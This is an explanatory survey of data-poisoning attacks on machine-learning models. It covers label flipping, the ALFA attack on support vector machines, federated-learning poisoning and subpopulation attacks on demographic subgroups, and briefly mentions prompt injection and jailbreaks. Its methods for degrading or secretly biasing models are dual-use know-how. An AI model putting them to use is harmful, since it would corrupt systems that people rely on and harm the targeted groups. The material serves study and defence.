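# Attacks on machine learning beyond backdoors: subgroup poisoning, availability attacks and manipulation at inference time

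## How models are trained and used, and where attackers interfere

Adversarial machine learning, which grew out of computer security, studies attacks on systems that learn from data and defences against those attacks. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers corrupted the data used to train a program to recognise network worms. Other researchers had shown in 2004 that spammers could alter their messages to get past simple spam filters. In 2013, two groups independently found a general method for computing small changes to an input that make a neural network misclassify it. Much of the later research concerns backdoors, where an attacker plants a behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears, but many attacks need no trigger. Some corrupt training data so that a model fails on one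 kind of input or on everything, while others tamper with the inputs, weights or software of a model in use.

### From raw data to a model in use

The simplest example is a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" and "legitimate". Its developers first collect examples, such as emails, photographs or program files. People or automatic tools then label each one. The result is a training set D of pairs (x, y), where x is the input and y is its label.

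Training fits a model to these pairs. The model contains adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights and written θ; an image network of moderate size has more than a hundred million of them. For each input the model outputs a probability for every class. A loss function L then measures the error as a single number, which is high when the model gives the labelled class a low probability. The training algorithm works out in which direction the loss falls fastest and moves the weights a small step that way:

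θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

Here ∇L is the gradient, the direction in which the loss increases fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The algorithm repeats this step on random batches of examples, usually over several passes through the data. It does not check whether the labels are true. If an attacker adds a set of poisoned examples D′, the algorithm minimises the loss on D and D′ together, as *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) formalises it. The poisoned examples affect the weights in the same way as the clean ones.

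Developers then test the model on labelled examples kept out of training, and deploy it if the score is good enough. Using the trained model to produce outputs is called inference. Over time the inputs drift from the original training data, so operators collect new examples and retrain.

Different people have access at each point. Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, distinguish eight roles: data owner, data provider, code provider, model provider, model trainer, model owner, service provider, and the client who uses the service. In their scheme, the first five can all poison a model. A client can attack only once the model is running.

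Data collection is the stage most open to attack, because large datasets draw on sources that nobody has vetted. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired domain on the list controls what later users download from it. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, cites a finding by Carlini and colleagues that a buyer could have controlled 0.01% of an image collection such as LAION-400M in this way. According to *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies, roughly $1,000 often buys enough control for effective poisoning, and for one dataset $60 was enough. Wikipedia publishes snapshots at known times, so an attacker who edits pages just beforehand can get false text into the snapshot before volunteers correct it. The same guidance cites an estimate that up to 6.5% of Wikipedia was vulnerable to this.

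An attacker who can add training examples cannot always choose their labels. For example, anyone can submit a program file to a malware-sharing service, but anti-virus tools decide whether the service records it as malicious. An attacker who cannot set the labels must use clean-label poison, whose labels look correct to a person who checks them. An attacker who also controls the labelling can use label flipping, which leaves the content unchanged and makes the label wrong.

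Attackers can also interfere with training through the code. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack on dropout, a routine that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. By manipulating the supposedly random choices, an attacker can lower accuracy on selected classes without changing the data. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model and send in weight updates, so any participant can submit a malicious update. If the test examples come from the same untrusted source as the training data, errors in the test labels can hide errors in the model.

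Once the model is in service, ordinary users can send it crafted inputs. Language models can also be attacked by people who never use the system. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) includes among them people who control a web page, email or document that the application will later retrieve. It also lists insiders with privileged access and suppliers who can alter model files or software packages. Access to those files and packages allows runtime tampering, which means changing the stored weights or the software that executes the model.

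Retraining gives attackers another chance to poison a model, and the documented real cases happened this way. In 2016 Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter, where it learned from its conversations. Users corrupted it in less than 24 hours, and the company took it down. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to shift what Gmail's filter classified as spam. Others submitted variants of one ransomware family to the VirusTotal service until the service misclassified that family. Vassilev and colleagues point out that all these attackers acted after the first release and relied on continuous updates. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) includes a feedback loop because hostile user feedback can re-enter the training data. *FRAME* (2025), a method for assessing such risks, includes retraining frequency among the factors that determine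 whether an attack is feasible.

### The NIST taxonomy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the most widely shared vocabulary for these attacks in NIST AI 100-2 E2025, a report by Vassilev and colleagues. The report treats predictive systems, such as classifiers, separately from generative ones, which produce text or images. Within each group, it sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge.

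The stage is either training or deployment. The goal is the property that the attacker wants to violate:

- **Availability:** other users lose timely and reliable access to a working system. Poisoning that ruins accuracy across the board belongs here, and so does resource exhaustion, in which inputs make a model slow or costly to run.
- **Integrity:** the system works, but produces outputs that serve the attacker.
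- **Privacy:** the system leaks its training data, its weights or other restricted information.
- **Misuse:** the attacker gets around restrictions that the owner placed on the outputs. NIST applies this goal only to generative systems.

Oprea (2021), in *Special Topics in Security and Privacy*, a set of lecture slides, crossed stage with goal in a grid. With misuse and some newer attacks added, it looks like this:

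| Stage | Availability | Integrity | Privacy | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Poisoning that degrades the whole model | Targeted, subpopulation and backdoor poisoning | Poisoning that makes a model leak more | Fine-tuning that removes refusals |
| Deployment | Resource exhaustion, prompt injection | Adversarial examples, prompt injection | Extraction of training data or of the model | Jailbreaks |

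Capability means what the attacker can change or reach. For predictive systems, NIST lists control of training data, the model, test inputs and source code, as well as query access. Query access means the attacker can send inputs and read the answers. The sixth entry, "label limit", is a restriction under which the attacker cannot choose the labels. For generative systems, NIST adds control of resources, such as documents that the model reads while it works.

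A white-box attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the training settings, while a black-box attacker may see only the model's outputs. Gray-box attacks lie between the two. White-box attackers are rare in practice, but defenders study them as the worst case. A black-box attacker can often make up for missing knowledge by training a surrogate model to stand in for the victim's, because attacks computed on one model frequently work on another. Jagielski and colleagues assume a typical intermediate attacker, who has never seen the victim's weights or exact training data but has similar data, can train a comparable model, and can add training examples without altering existing ones.

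*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) instead classifies attacks by whether influence runs from data to model, model to data, data to data or model to model. Poisoning and jailbreaks fall into the same class because both use data to change what a model does. This grouping shows how one attack can prepare for another, but it puts together attackers with very different access, which largely determines which defences are relevant.

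### Measuring the damage

An attacker who wants a model to fail on some inputs usually wants it to keep working on the rest. Two quantities capture this. Let f be the model that results from clean training and g the model that results from the same procedure after poisoning. Jagielski and colleagues mark out the inputs under attack with a filter function, a rule that returns 1 for inputs in the chosen group and 0 for all others. Then:

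Target damage = P(g(x) ≠ y, for x in the group) − P(f(x) ≠ y, for x in the group)

Collateral damage = P(g(x) ≠ y, for x outside the group) − P(f(x) ≠ y, for x outside the group)

Each is a difference between two error rates, so mistakes that the clean model would have made do not count. In one experiment, a face classifier's accuracy on people over 60 whom the dataset groups as Latino or Middle Eastern fell from 100% to 60%, a target damage of 40 percentage points. They measure both quantities on test examples that the attacker never saw, which shows whether the harm extends to the whole group.

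Three kinds of poisoning also differ in how many inputs the filter selects. In targeted poisoning, it selects a single input or a handful known in advance. In an availability attack, it selects every input, leaving none on which to measure collateral damage. Subpopulation attacks fall between these two. NIST discusses them under targeted poisoning, but the difference matters in practice because, unlike targeted poisoning, they also harm people and cases that the attacker did not pick beforehand and has never encountered.

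Attack size also needs two measures. The poison budget is the attacker's share of the whole training set. The poisoning rate α is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean examples in the targeted subgroup. For a subgroup of 250 in a training set of 25,000, α = 0.5 means 125 poisoned examples, which is a budget of only about 0.5%. An attacker can therefore poison a subgroup heavily with a budget far below the 10% or 20% that Jagielski and colleagues attribute to earlier work on availability and backdoor attacks.

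### What separates a backdoor from other attacks

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. In BadNets (2017), the best-known early example, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they had chosen. The trained model handled ordinary images normally but assigned any image with the patch to that class.

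A backdoor does not fit on the scale from one input to all inputs. The attacker wants no extra errors on natural inputs and aims the target damage at inputs that carry a trigger, which someone must add. Vassilev and colleagues call backdoor attacks the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and test inputs. Subpopulation and availability poisoning affect ordinary inputs from ordinary users, so the attacker has nothing more to do after training. However, the attacker cannot switch the failure on and off, and a tester who examines the affected group can find it without knowing a secret trigger. Adversarial examples and prompt injection also need a manipulated input, but they exploit a weakness that the model already has.

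Backdoors and subpopulation attacks are harder to tell apart in language models. NIST classifies an attack as targeted poisoning if it makes a model give degenerate answers to queries that contain a particular word or phrase. A useful test is whether that phrase occurs naturally in queries. If it is a strange string that only the attacker would type, the attack is effectively a backdoor. Ordinary users type the names of companies and politicians every day, so an attack that uses one of these behaves like an attack on a subpopulation.

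### Three senses of stealth

Researchers often call an attack stealthy without saying who it is hidden from. The word covers three separate properties, and an attack can have one without the others.

**The altered data look normal.** *SAGE* notes that clean-label poison passes an inspection that would immediately expose a flipped label. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) ranks attacks by how much a statistical check must compare to detect them. The crudest attacks change the number of examples. Subtler ones change how often a single feature occurs, and subtler still are those that change only how often two features occur together. In a set of portraits, for instance, the shares of women and of smiling people could stay fixed while the share of smiling women rises. The computation needed to check every combination grows exponentially with the number of features.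 The ranking assumes a defender who knows the statistics of the clean data, which few do, so it is more useful for comparing attacks than for detecting them. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) describes a trade-off between how much effect a poisoning attack has and how well it is hidden.

**The overall test score looks normal after subgroup poisoning**, so a developer deciding whether to deploy the model can miss the attack. If the attacked group makes up a share s of the test set, overall error rises by s × target damage + (1 − s) × collateral damage. For a group of 1%, a target damage of 40 points and no collateral damage, the rise is 0.4 points, which is easy to mistake for chance variation between training runs. Availability poisoning causes a much more visible drop. When Duddu and colleagues poisoned 5% of the data in CIFAR-10, a standard image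 benchmark, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 78.2%. On the harder CIFAR-100, it fell from 62.2% to 33.7%. The NSA guidance advises operators to treat slow decline as probable drift and abrupt change as a probable attack. That rule suits drops this large, but it would miss a narrow attack or one introduced gradually through retraining.

Jagielski and colleagues call their subpopulation attacks "extremely stealthy", which is accurate in this sense. But their basic method flips labels, so a person who checked the right few dozen examples would see that the labels were wrong.

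**The user sees a normal-looking answer.** A misclassified photograph still comes back with a valid label, and a programming assistant that suggests insecure code can return code that runs. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar risk in industrial plants, where operators often retrain attack detectors on recent sensor readings. An attacker who imitates corrupted sensors during retraining can train the detector to accept them, so the operator sees no alarm during the real attack. Resource exhaustion, by contrast, leaves the training data and the model's test score unchanged, but users notice the delay.

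## Changing the labels of training examples

Label flipping needs no technical skill. An attacker can mark a spam email as legitimate, and the model learns from the false label the next time it is trained. The damage depends less on how many labels are wrong than on which ones. A classifier can withstand a large share of wrong labels scattered evenly over the data, but a much smaller number of well-chosen flips can make it no better than random guessing.

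### Who can change labels

Paid annotators are the most obvious risk. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, point to crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where many strangers label data quickly with limited quality control.

Users can also flip labels wherever a service learns from their feedback. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, give the example of a shared spam filter, where anyone with an account can mislabel their own mail. They also mention PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files whose users are asked to check its results. Another example is websites that pay workers to run spam campaigns on social networks. Detectors of such campaigns learn from data collected on those sites, so the sites' administrators can corrupt that data.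 People who rate chatbot answers have similar influence, because developers train language models on their preferences.

An attacker can sometimes get examples mislabeled without changing the labels directly. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack in which someone sends ordinary-looking emails from a blacklisted address. The spam filter labels them as spam because of the sender, and when it is later trained on them, it learns to treat their ordinary wording as a sign of spam.

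Most of these people can mislabel only the examples they handle. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) notes that changing or removing data already in the training set typically requires administrative access, which in practice only an insider or an intruder would have. Many experiments nevertheless let the attacker change any label in the dataset, so they measure what an insider could do.

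### Evenly spread flips

A spam classifier has two classes, positive (spam) and negative (legitimate). Here η is the true probability that a given input is positive, not the training step size, which often has the same symbol. The best possible classifier predicts positive whenever η is above one half.

Now suppose that someone flips every label with the same probability ρ. The input carries a positive label in two cases: it is positive and keeps its label, or it is negative and loses it. The observed probability of a positive label is therefore

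η(1 − ρ) + (1 − η)ρ = (1 − 2ρ)η + ρ

Subtracting one half from this gives

(1 − 2ρ)(η − ½)

When ρ is below one half, the first factor is positive, so the observed probability stays on the same side of one half as the true one. For example, if an email is 90% likely to be spam and ρ is 0.3, the observed probability is 66%. A model that learns the observed probabilities correctly still makes the right decision. At ρ = 0.5 the labels carry no information, and above 0.5 the model learns to choose the less likely label.

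Random flips still make learning harder, because they narrow the gap between the observed probability and one half. The number of examples needed to detect a gap grows roughly with the inverse square of its size. At ρ = 0.4 the gap is a fifth of its size without flips, so training needs about 25 times as much data. A rate of random flips that has little effect on a model trained on a large dataset can therefore harm one trained on a small dataset.

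The tolerance for flipped labels rises with the number of classes. If flips are spread evenly over the wrong labels among K classes, an unambiguous input keeps its true label with probability 1 − ρ and receives each wrong label with probability ρ/(K − 1). The true label remains the most common until ρ reaches (K − 1)/K, which is 90% for ten classes. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that this limit holds for any classifier whose probability estimates become exact as the data grow, and that some deep networks meet this condition.

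### Flips in one direction

An attacker who wants spam to get through has no reason to flip labels both ways. Suppose they relabel only positives, at rate ρ. An input then carries a positive label only if it is positive and escapes the flip, so the observed probability is (1 − ρ)η. The model predicts positive where this exceeds one half, which means where

η > 0.5/(1 − ρ)

With 40% of spam labels flipped (ρ = 0.4), the threshold for blocking an email rises from a 50% probability of spam to 83%, so an email that is 75% likely to be spam now gets through. At ρ = 0.5, the threshold reaches 100% and the filter blocks nothing. If spam makes up a tenth of the training set, ρ = 0.4 requires flipping only 4% of all labels.

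The new errors fall on inputs with η between 0.5 and 0.83. Just below 0.83, the clean model is wrong 17% of the time and the poisoned model 83% of the time, about five times as often. In general, this worst-case factor is 1/(1 − 2ρ), which matches a formula for unequal flip rates that Priebe and colleagues take from earlier work. But when the classes are easy to tell apart, few inputs fall in the affected range, so flipping fewer than half of the positives has little effect.

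One-sided flips are also partly reversible. Because (1 − ρ)η rises with η, the model still ranks inputs correctly and only its cut-off is wrong. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) likewise notes that the best classifier for clean data is also a classifier for the flipped data with a different cut-off. Reeve and Kabán (2019) show how to find that cut-off in *Fast Rates for a kNN Classifier Robust to Unknown Asymmetric Label Noise*. If negatives flip at rate p₀ and positives at rate p₁, the observed probability is (1 − p₀ − p₁)η + p₀ and the right cut-off is (1 + p₀ − p₁)/2, which is 0.3 in the spam example.

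The defender does not know the flip rates but can estimate them. If some inputs are certain to be positive, the highest observed probability of a positive label is 1 − p₁, or 0.6 in the example. Reeve and Kabán analysed this idea mathematically for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by a vote among the most similar training examples. The corrected classifier learns almost as fast as it would from clean labels, whereas the uncorrected one may never reach the best possible accuracy, however much data it receives. The correction assumes that the chance of a flip depends only on the class, which is not true when an attacker picks examples one by one.

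One-sided flips are also possible with many classes. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) derives the observed probability of class i as (1 − Σeⱼ)pᵢ + eᵢ, where pᵢ is its true probability and eᵢ is the rate at which examples of each other class receive label i. Equal rates add the same amount to every class, which preserves their ranking. If an attacker relabels examples only as one class, only that class gains. Suppose an input has a 60% chance of being class A and a 40% chance of being class B. Relabelling 20% of the examples of every other class as B changes the observed probabilities to 48% for A and 52% for B, so the prediction changes from A to B.

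### Choosing labels to attack a support vector machine

The first detailed experiments on chosen label flips used support vector machines (SVMs). An SVM separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible, while tolerating some examples on the wrong side. The boundary is straight in a linear SVM and can curve in an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel. In a preliminary study, *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) showed that an attacker who controls some of the training data can subvert an SVM, and proposed a modified version designed to resist such attacks. A year later, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert framed choosing which labels to flip as an optimisation problem.

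**Objective.** The attacker wants the flipped labels that give the trained SVM the highest possible loss on test data.

**Flip budget.** Each label flip has a cost, and the total cost must not exceed a limit C. In the experiments every flip cost 1, so C was the maximum number of flips.

Choosing which labels to flip is difficult because each flip can move the boundary and so change the value of all the others. To be sure of finding the best set, the attacker would have to retrain the SVM for every possible combination. There are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300; Xiao and colleagues tried an exhaustive search and stopped it after a month.

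They simplified the problem by looking instead for a set of labels that the original SVM fits badly and the retrained SVM fits well. For both to be true, retraining must have moved the boundary a long way.

The ALFA algorithm searches for the best labels to flip. It makes a second copy of every training example with the opposite label and gives the two copies weights that add up to 1. It then alternates between retraining the SVM with the weights fixed and adjusting the weights, within the budget, with the SVM fixed. This usually settles after 5 to 10 rounds and takes about three seconds for 300 examples. Finally, ALFA flips the labels whose opposite copies have the highest weights, until the budget runs out.

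Xiao and colleagues compared ALFA with three simpler rules for choosing which labels to flip. One chose at random, one started with the examples nearest the boundary, as a careless annotator might, and one started with the furthest, where the right label is most obvious. On artificial data with 20 of 100 training labels flipped, ALFA raised the error of an RBF SVM from 3.2% to 32.4% on one pattern and from 5.1% to 40.8% on another, while random flips hardly changed the error.

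They also used ten real datasets and recorded what share of labels each method had to flip before the SVM did no better than guessing, which means 50% error on a balanced test set. The averages over the ten datasets, with 200 training examples in each, are:

| Labels flipped | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 41.6% | 26.9% |
| Nearest the boundary first | 70.8% | 62.9% |
| Furthest from the boundary first | 27.5% | 17.2% |
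| Chosen by ALFA | 27.3% | 11.0% |

Which labels are flipped matters, but ALFA's elaborate search helped only against the RBF SVM. On linear SVMs, flipping the most obvious examples first did as well on average and beat ALFA on four of the ten datasets. Flips near the boundary did little because an SVM already tolerates errors there.

These figures probably overstate the danger to larger systems. The attacker knew the whole training set and could change any label in it. The training sets were also tiny, and for RBF SVMs, the share of labels the attacker had to flip grew with the size of the set. On the a9a dataset, it rose from 7.7% with 100 examples to 14.1% with 300. Some of the RBF SVMs were already inaccurate before the attack. On covtype, where ALFA needed to flip only 2.2% of the labels, the initial error was above a third.

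The modified SVM from Biggio and colleagues resisted random label flips but failed badly against ALFA. A defence tested only on random errors may offer little protection against a deliberate attack. Certificates against label flips hold whichever labels are flipped, up to a stated number.

Later attacks extended the approach to other models. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues added two search methods, including one that looks for groups of flips that reinforce each other. Ramirez and colleagues report that an attack by Paudice and colleagues multiplied the error by 6.0 on handwritten digits, 4.5 on spam and 2.8 on breast cancer data. That attack also assumed full knowledge of the training data and the learning algorithm. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a label-flipping method whose effects carry over to black-box models, so full knowledge may not always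 be necessary.

### Wrong labels in deep networks

Deep networks withstand random label flips well, even though they can memorise their training data completely, including arbitrary wrong labels. When Priebe and colleagues trained image networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 with randomly flipped labels, accuracy declined very slowly until the share of wrong labels approached the theoretical limit of 90%.

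The order in which networks learn is part of the explanation. According to earlier research cited by Priebe and colleagues, correctly labelled examples dominate the gradient early in training, so the network learns the real pattern first and the wrong labels gain influence later. Stopping training early therefore limits memorisation of the wrong labels, although the mathematical guarantee is weak. One proof covers error rates only up to 1/(4(K − 1)), where K is the number of classes. With ten classes that is 2.8%, far below what networks withstand in experiments.

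Memorisation can also help an attacker. Zhao and colleagues point out that a large network can store poisoned examples without losing much accuracy on clean inputs, which helps hide a narrow attack.

Concentrating the flips in fewer classes sharply lowers the tolerance. In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) calculated that the tipping point is s/(s + 1) when each class loses examples to only s other classes, however many classes there are in total. If each class loses examples to only one other class, the tipping point is 50%.

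Their tests on CIFAR-10 fit this prediction. They used CleanLab, a method that removes examples with suspicious labels before training. When all the mislabeled examples in a class were given the same wrong label, accuracy was 83.4% with 40% of labels wrong and 21.7% with 60% wrong. When the wrong labels were spread across five other classes, accuracy with 60% wrong was still 81.7%.

An attacker can also concentrate label flips on a small group of similar inputs. Most labels in that group can then be wrong while the overall flip rate stays low. Subpopulation attacks use flipped labels in this way.

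Oyen and colleagues concluded that label flips do the most harm on inputs where the true class is far more likely than the next most likely class. These obvious cases resemble the ones that worked best against linear SVMs. In artificial data with ten classes, such flips significantly reduced a small network's accuracy when only 10% of labels were wrong.

The evidence from real images is less clear. Oyen and colleagues compared label flips that depended only on an image's class with flips that also depended on its appearance. With 40% of labels wrong and two possible wrong classes, a training method called MixUp reached 86.3% accuracy when the flips depended only on class and 78.3% when they also depended on appearance. But with one possible wrong class, another method did better when the flips also depended on appearance (74.7% against 57.4%). Every method in these image tests was designed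 to cope with wrong labels, so the results do not show how an unprotected network would perform. The flips also followed visual similarity, as an honest annotator's mistakes might, and were not chosen to do the most harm.

### Label flipping in federated learning

Federated learning gives attackers direct control over labels because each participant, or client, keeps its training data private. In the standard method, federated averaging, a central server averages the clients' updates and gives more weight to clients with more examples.

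Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, measured what happens when some clients lie. They took an image network already trained to recognise ten kinds of sketch and had ten clients update its final layer over 50 rounds. Malicious clients relabelled all their circles as doughnuts. The attack's success rate was the share of 500 correctly drawn circles that the final model classified as doughnuts. Perifanis and Pavlidis ran the same attacks against FLTrust, a defence that compares each update with one computed from clean data:

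| Malicious clients | Share of all circles relabelled | Success, federated averaging | Success, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1 of 10 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 5 of 10 | 21.4% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 3 of 10 | 64.3% | 12.6% | 0.8% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 97.8% | 97.8% |

Five malicious clients had no effect, but three did some damage because they happened to hold most of the circles. Perifanis and Pavlidis explain that averaging the clients' updates has roughly the same effect as training on all their data together. The model learns to classify circles as doughnuts only if most circles are labelled that way, as the one-sided derivation predicts for classes that are easy to tell apart.

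The damage at 64.3% was smaller than that derivation would suggest. The model had learned the correct labels before the attack began, and the success rate was still rising when the experiment ended. The original training data also included 403 of the 500 test circles, which may have made them harder to flip. Each figure comes from a single run.

The attack barely affected accuracy on examples other than circles. Relabelling all the circles lowered overall accuracy by 9.7 percentage points, close to the 10 points that would be lost by misclassifying only the circles, which made up a tenth of the test set.

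By contrast, a backdoor in the same system with five malicious clients worked on 31.3% of test images that carried the trigger, although only 10% of all training examples were poisoned. Training on correctly labelled circles can counteract the effect of mislabelled ones, but no clean example pairs the trigger with a correct label to counteract the backdoor.

FLTrust requires the server to hold a small clean dataset, in this case 1,000 images. In each round, the server computes its own update from these images and gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction. It also rescales all updates to the same size. With three malicious clients, this cut their combined weight from 34.3% to 19.0% and almost eliminated the attack's effect. When every client was malicious, the defence only delayed the attack by a few rounds, since there were no honest updates to favour.

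Limiting the size of updates is less promising. *AntiFLipper* (2025) notes that clients with flipped labels can produce updates of ordinary size because they follow the normal training procedure. The paper proposes asking each client how accurate the shared model is on its own data, then comparing the answer with the accuracy expected for that client's mix of classes. A client with flipped labels should report unusually low accuracy, because the model's correct answers disagree with the client's labels. The comparison accounts for the mix of classes because an honest client may also report low accuracy if it holds many examples of a difficult class.

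## Poisoning that makes a model fail on one subgroup

Subpopulation attacks make a model fail on one kind of input while it keeps working on others. Jagielski and colleagues introduced these attacks and showed that they succeed on photographs, film reviews and census records. The attacks do far more damage to some subgroups than to others, and researchers later ran experiments to find out why.

### A worked example

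Suppose a bank trains a model on 10,000 past loans to predict who will repay. One small town accounts for 100 of them, with 90 labeled "repaid" (positive) and 10 labeled "defaulted" (negative). Suppose also that the model follows the local majority, giving every applicant from the town the more common label among the town's past loans. It therefore predicts that they will all repay, and is right 90% of the time.

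An attacker who can only add records needs 81 false defaults. The town then has 91 negative labels and 90 positive ones, and the model's answer reverses. An attacker who can change existing labels needs only 41 flips, because each flip removes a positive label and adds a negative one. That leaves 49 positive labels and 51 negative ones, while 40 flips would produce a tie. Either attack corrupts less than 1% of the training set. If the attacker scattered 81 wrong labels at random over all the loans, on average fewer than one would land in the town.

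The model now predicts default for every applicant from the town, and its accuracy there falls from 90% to 10%. Since only 1% of applicants come from the town, overall accuracy falls by 0.01 × 80 = 0.8 percentage points if the attack does not reduce accuracy for other applicants.

Real models do not count votes within predefined groups. How closely they behave as if they did largely determines how well the attack works.

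### Choosing the subgroup and adding the poison

To give the attacker data similar to the victim's, Jagielski and colleagues split each benchmark into three parts that shared no examples: a training set for the victim, an auxiliary set for the attacker, and a test set for measuring the damage. For CIFAR-10, the training and auxiliary sets each held 25,000 images.

An attacker who already knows which subgroup to harm can use FeatureMatch, which selects every example whose annotations match a chosen combination, such as a particular race and age band. The annotations can be columns in the data, or the attacker can add them by hand.

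The alternative, ClusterMatch, requires no annotations and finds groups of inputs that a neural network already treats as similar. Each layer of a network converts an input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and similar inputs get similar representations. The attacker trains a surrogate model on the auxiliary set, records the representation of every example and compresses each one to ten numbers. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then assigns each example to the nearest of k centres. A new input belongs to the subgroup if its nearest centre is the one the attacker chose.

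The experiments mostly used 100 clusters, but using 50 to 400 gave similar results. The choice of layer mattered more. On CIFAR-10, average target damage in the five worst-hit clusters was 18.7 percentage points when the clusters were based on raw pixels and 32.7 points when they were based on the last layer. The later layers represent the distinctions the model uses to make decisions, so it is easier to change the model's predictions for a whole cluster found there. Such clusters do not always match a category that a person would name. In a set of face photographs, one cluster contained mostly older white men and another mostly men with beards or darker skin.

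Finally, the attacker takes examples of the subgroup from the auxiliary set, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the training set. The poisoning rate α determines how many. If there are more than two classes, the attacker uses the wrong label that gives the highest loss. Using a single label teaches the model a consistent false rule instead of splitting the poisoned examples among several classes. For small image models, Jagielski and colleagues increased the damage by adjusting the pixels with influence functions, which estimate how each training example affects a prediction.

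### Damage on four datasets

The four datasets were CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of object; UTKFace, face photographs that the models had to classify by gender; IMDB, positive and negative film reviews; and UCI Adult, US census records for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

Jagielski and colleagues compared a small model with a large one on UTKFace, IMDB and CIFAR-10. For UTKFace and IMDB, they started both models from the same pretrained network, retraining only the end of it for the small model and all of it for the large one. For CIFAR-10, they trained the small model from scratch and used VGG-16, a pretrained network with 134 million adjustable weights, as the large one.

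The table gives the average target damage, in percentage points, for the five worst-hit clusters in each case. The last column gives the average collateral damage of those attacks at α = 1.

| Dataset and model | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small | 16.3 | 32.7 | 48.0 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, large | 29.4 | 61.6 | 62.7 | 1.3 |
| UTKFace, small | 9.4 | 13.2 | 33.5 | 0.3 |
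| UTKFace, large | 24.4 | 38.5 | 43.2 | 2.9 |
| IMDB, small | 1.4 | 2.9 | 6.1 | −0.3 |
| IMDB, large | 3.5 | 12.9 | 30.3 | 0.5 |
| UCI Adult | 19.1 | 34.3 | 36.7 | 1.4 |

The attacks needed few examples. In the worst-hit UTKFace cluster, adding 29 images to a training set of 7,000 raised the large model's error by 50 points. The attacks harmed the large models more than the small ones on all three datasets, even though the large models were more accurate before the attack.

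These averages cover only the five clusters, out of 100 (or 30 for IMDB), where the attack did the most damage on the test set, so they don't represent typical subgroups. With 100 clusters, a UTKFace cluster has only about 60 test images, so some of the highest figures are probably partly due to chance. A real attacker would have to find the vulnerable clusters in advance by testing the attack on the auxiliary data.

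The collateral damage also makes the attack somewhat easier to notice than the loan example suggests. A CIFAR-10 cluster makes up about 1% of the data, so a target damage of 61.6 points adds only about 0.6 points to the large model's overall error. The collateral damage adds another 1.3 points, so most of the added error comes from inputs the attacker did not want to affect.

All these attackers knew the victim's architecture. When Jagielski and colleagues built the CIFAR-10 clusters with a different network, ResNet-50, and attacked VGG-16, the average damage at α = 1 fell by about three quarters, from 61.6 to 15.7 points. Doubling the amount of poison hardly changed the result. They conclude that an attacker does not need to know the architecture, which is true, but the attack was much weaker without that knowledge. One possible reason is that a cluster in one network's representation may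 be scattered across several regions in another's.

#### Named demographic groups

Jagielski and colleagues used FeatureMatch to target groups that people would recognise. On UCI Adult at α = 2, accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. On UTKFace, accuracy for white people aged 30 to 45 fell by 15.2 points. The largest loss on UTKFace was the 40 points mentioned earlier, among people over 60 in the Latino and Middle Eastern category. It was exactly the same at every poisoning rate, which suggests that this group had only a handful of test images.

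The UTKFace model received only pixels and was trained only to predict gender. It could still learn a false rule about one age band of one race, so its representation must have contained information about both age and race.

Attacks on a named group usually do less damage. At α = 2, the five worst-hit FeatureMatch groups lost an average of 19.2 points on UTKFace and 19.5 on UCI Adult, compared with 33.5 and 36.7 for ClusterMatch.

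### A limit on automatic defences

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that some learners cannot defend themselves against this attack by any calculation on the training data alone. The proof rests on three assumptions:

- The data consist of k subgroups that do not overlap, and the learner knows which subgroup each example belongs to.
- The learner gives one answer for a whole subgroup and bases it only on the labels in that subgroup. The paper calls such a learner locally dependent.
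- There are two classes, and the learner chooses the answer that makes the fewest errors on the training set. In other words, it follows the local majority.

Under these assumptions, for any training set of n examples, an attacker can always find a set of at most n/k poisoned examples that leaves the learner with no better than an even chance of keeping its original answers. If the n examples fall into k subgroups, the smallest subgroup has at most n/k of them. The attacker adds a copy of that subgroup with every label reversed. The subgroup now contains both labels equally often, and it would look the same if the original labels had been the false ones, so nothing in the data distinguishes the true labels from the false ones.

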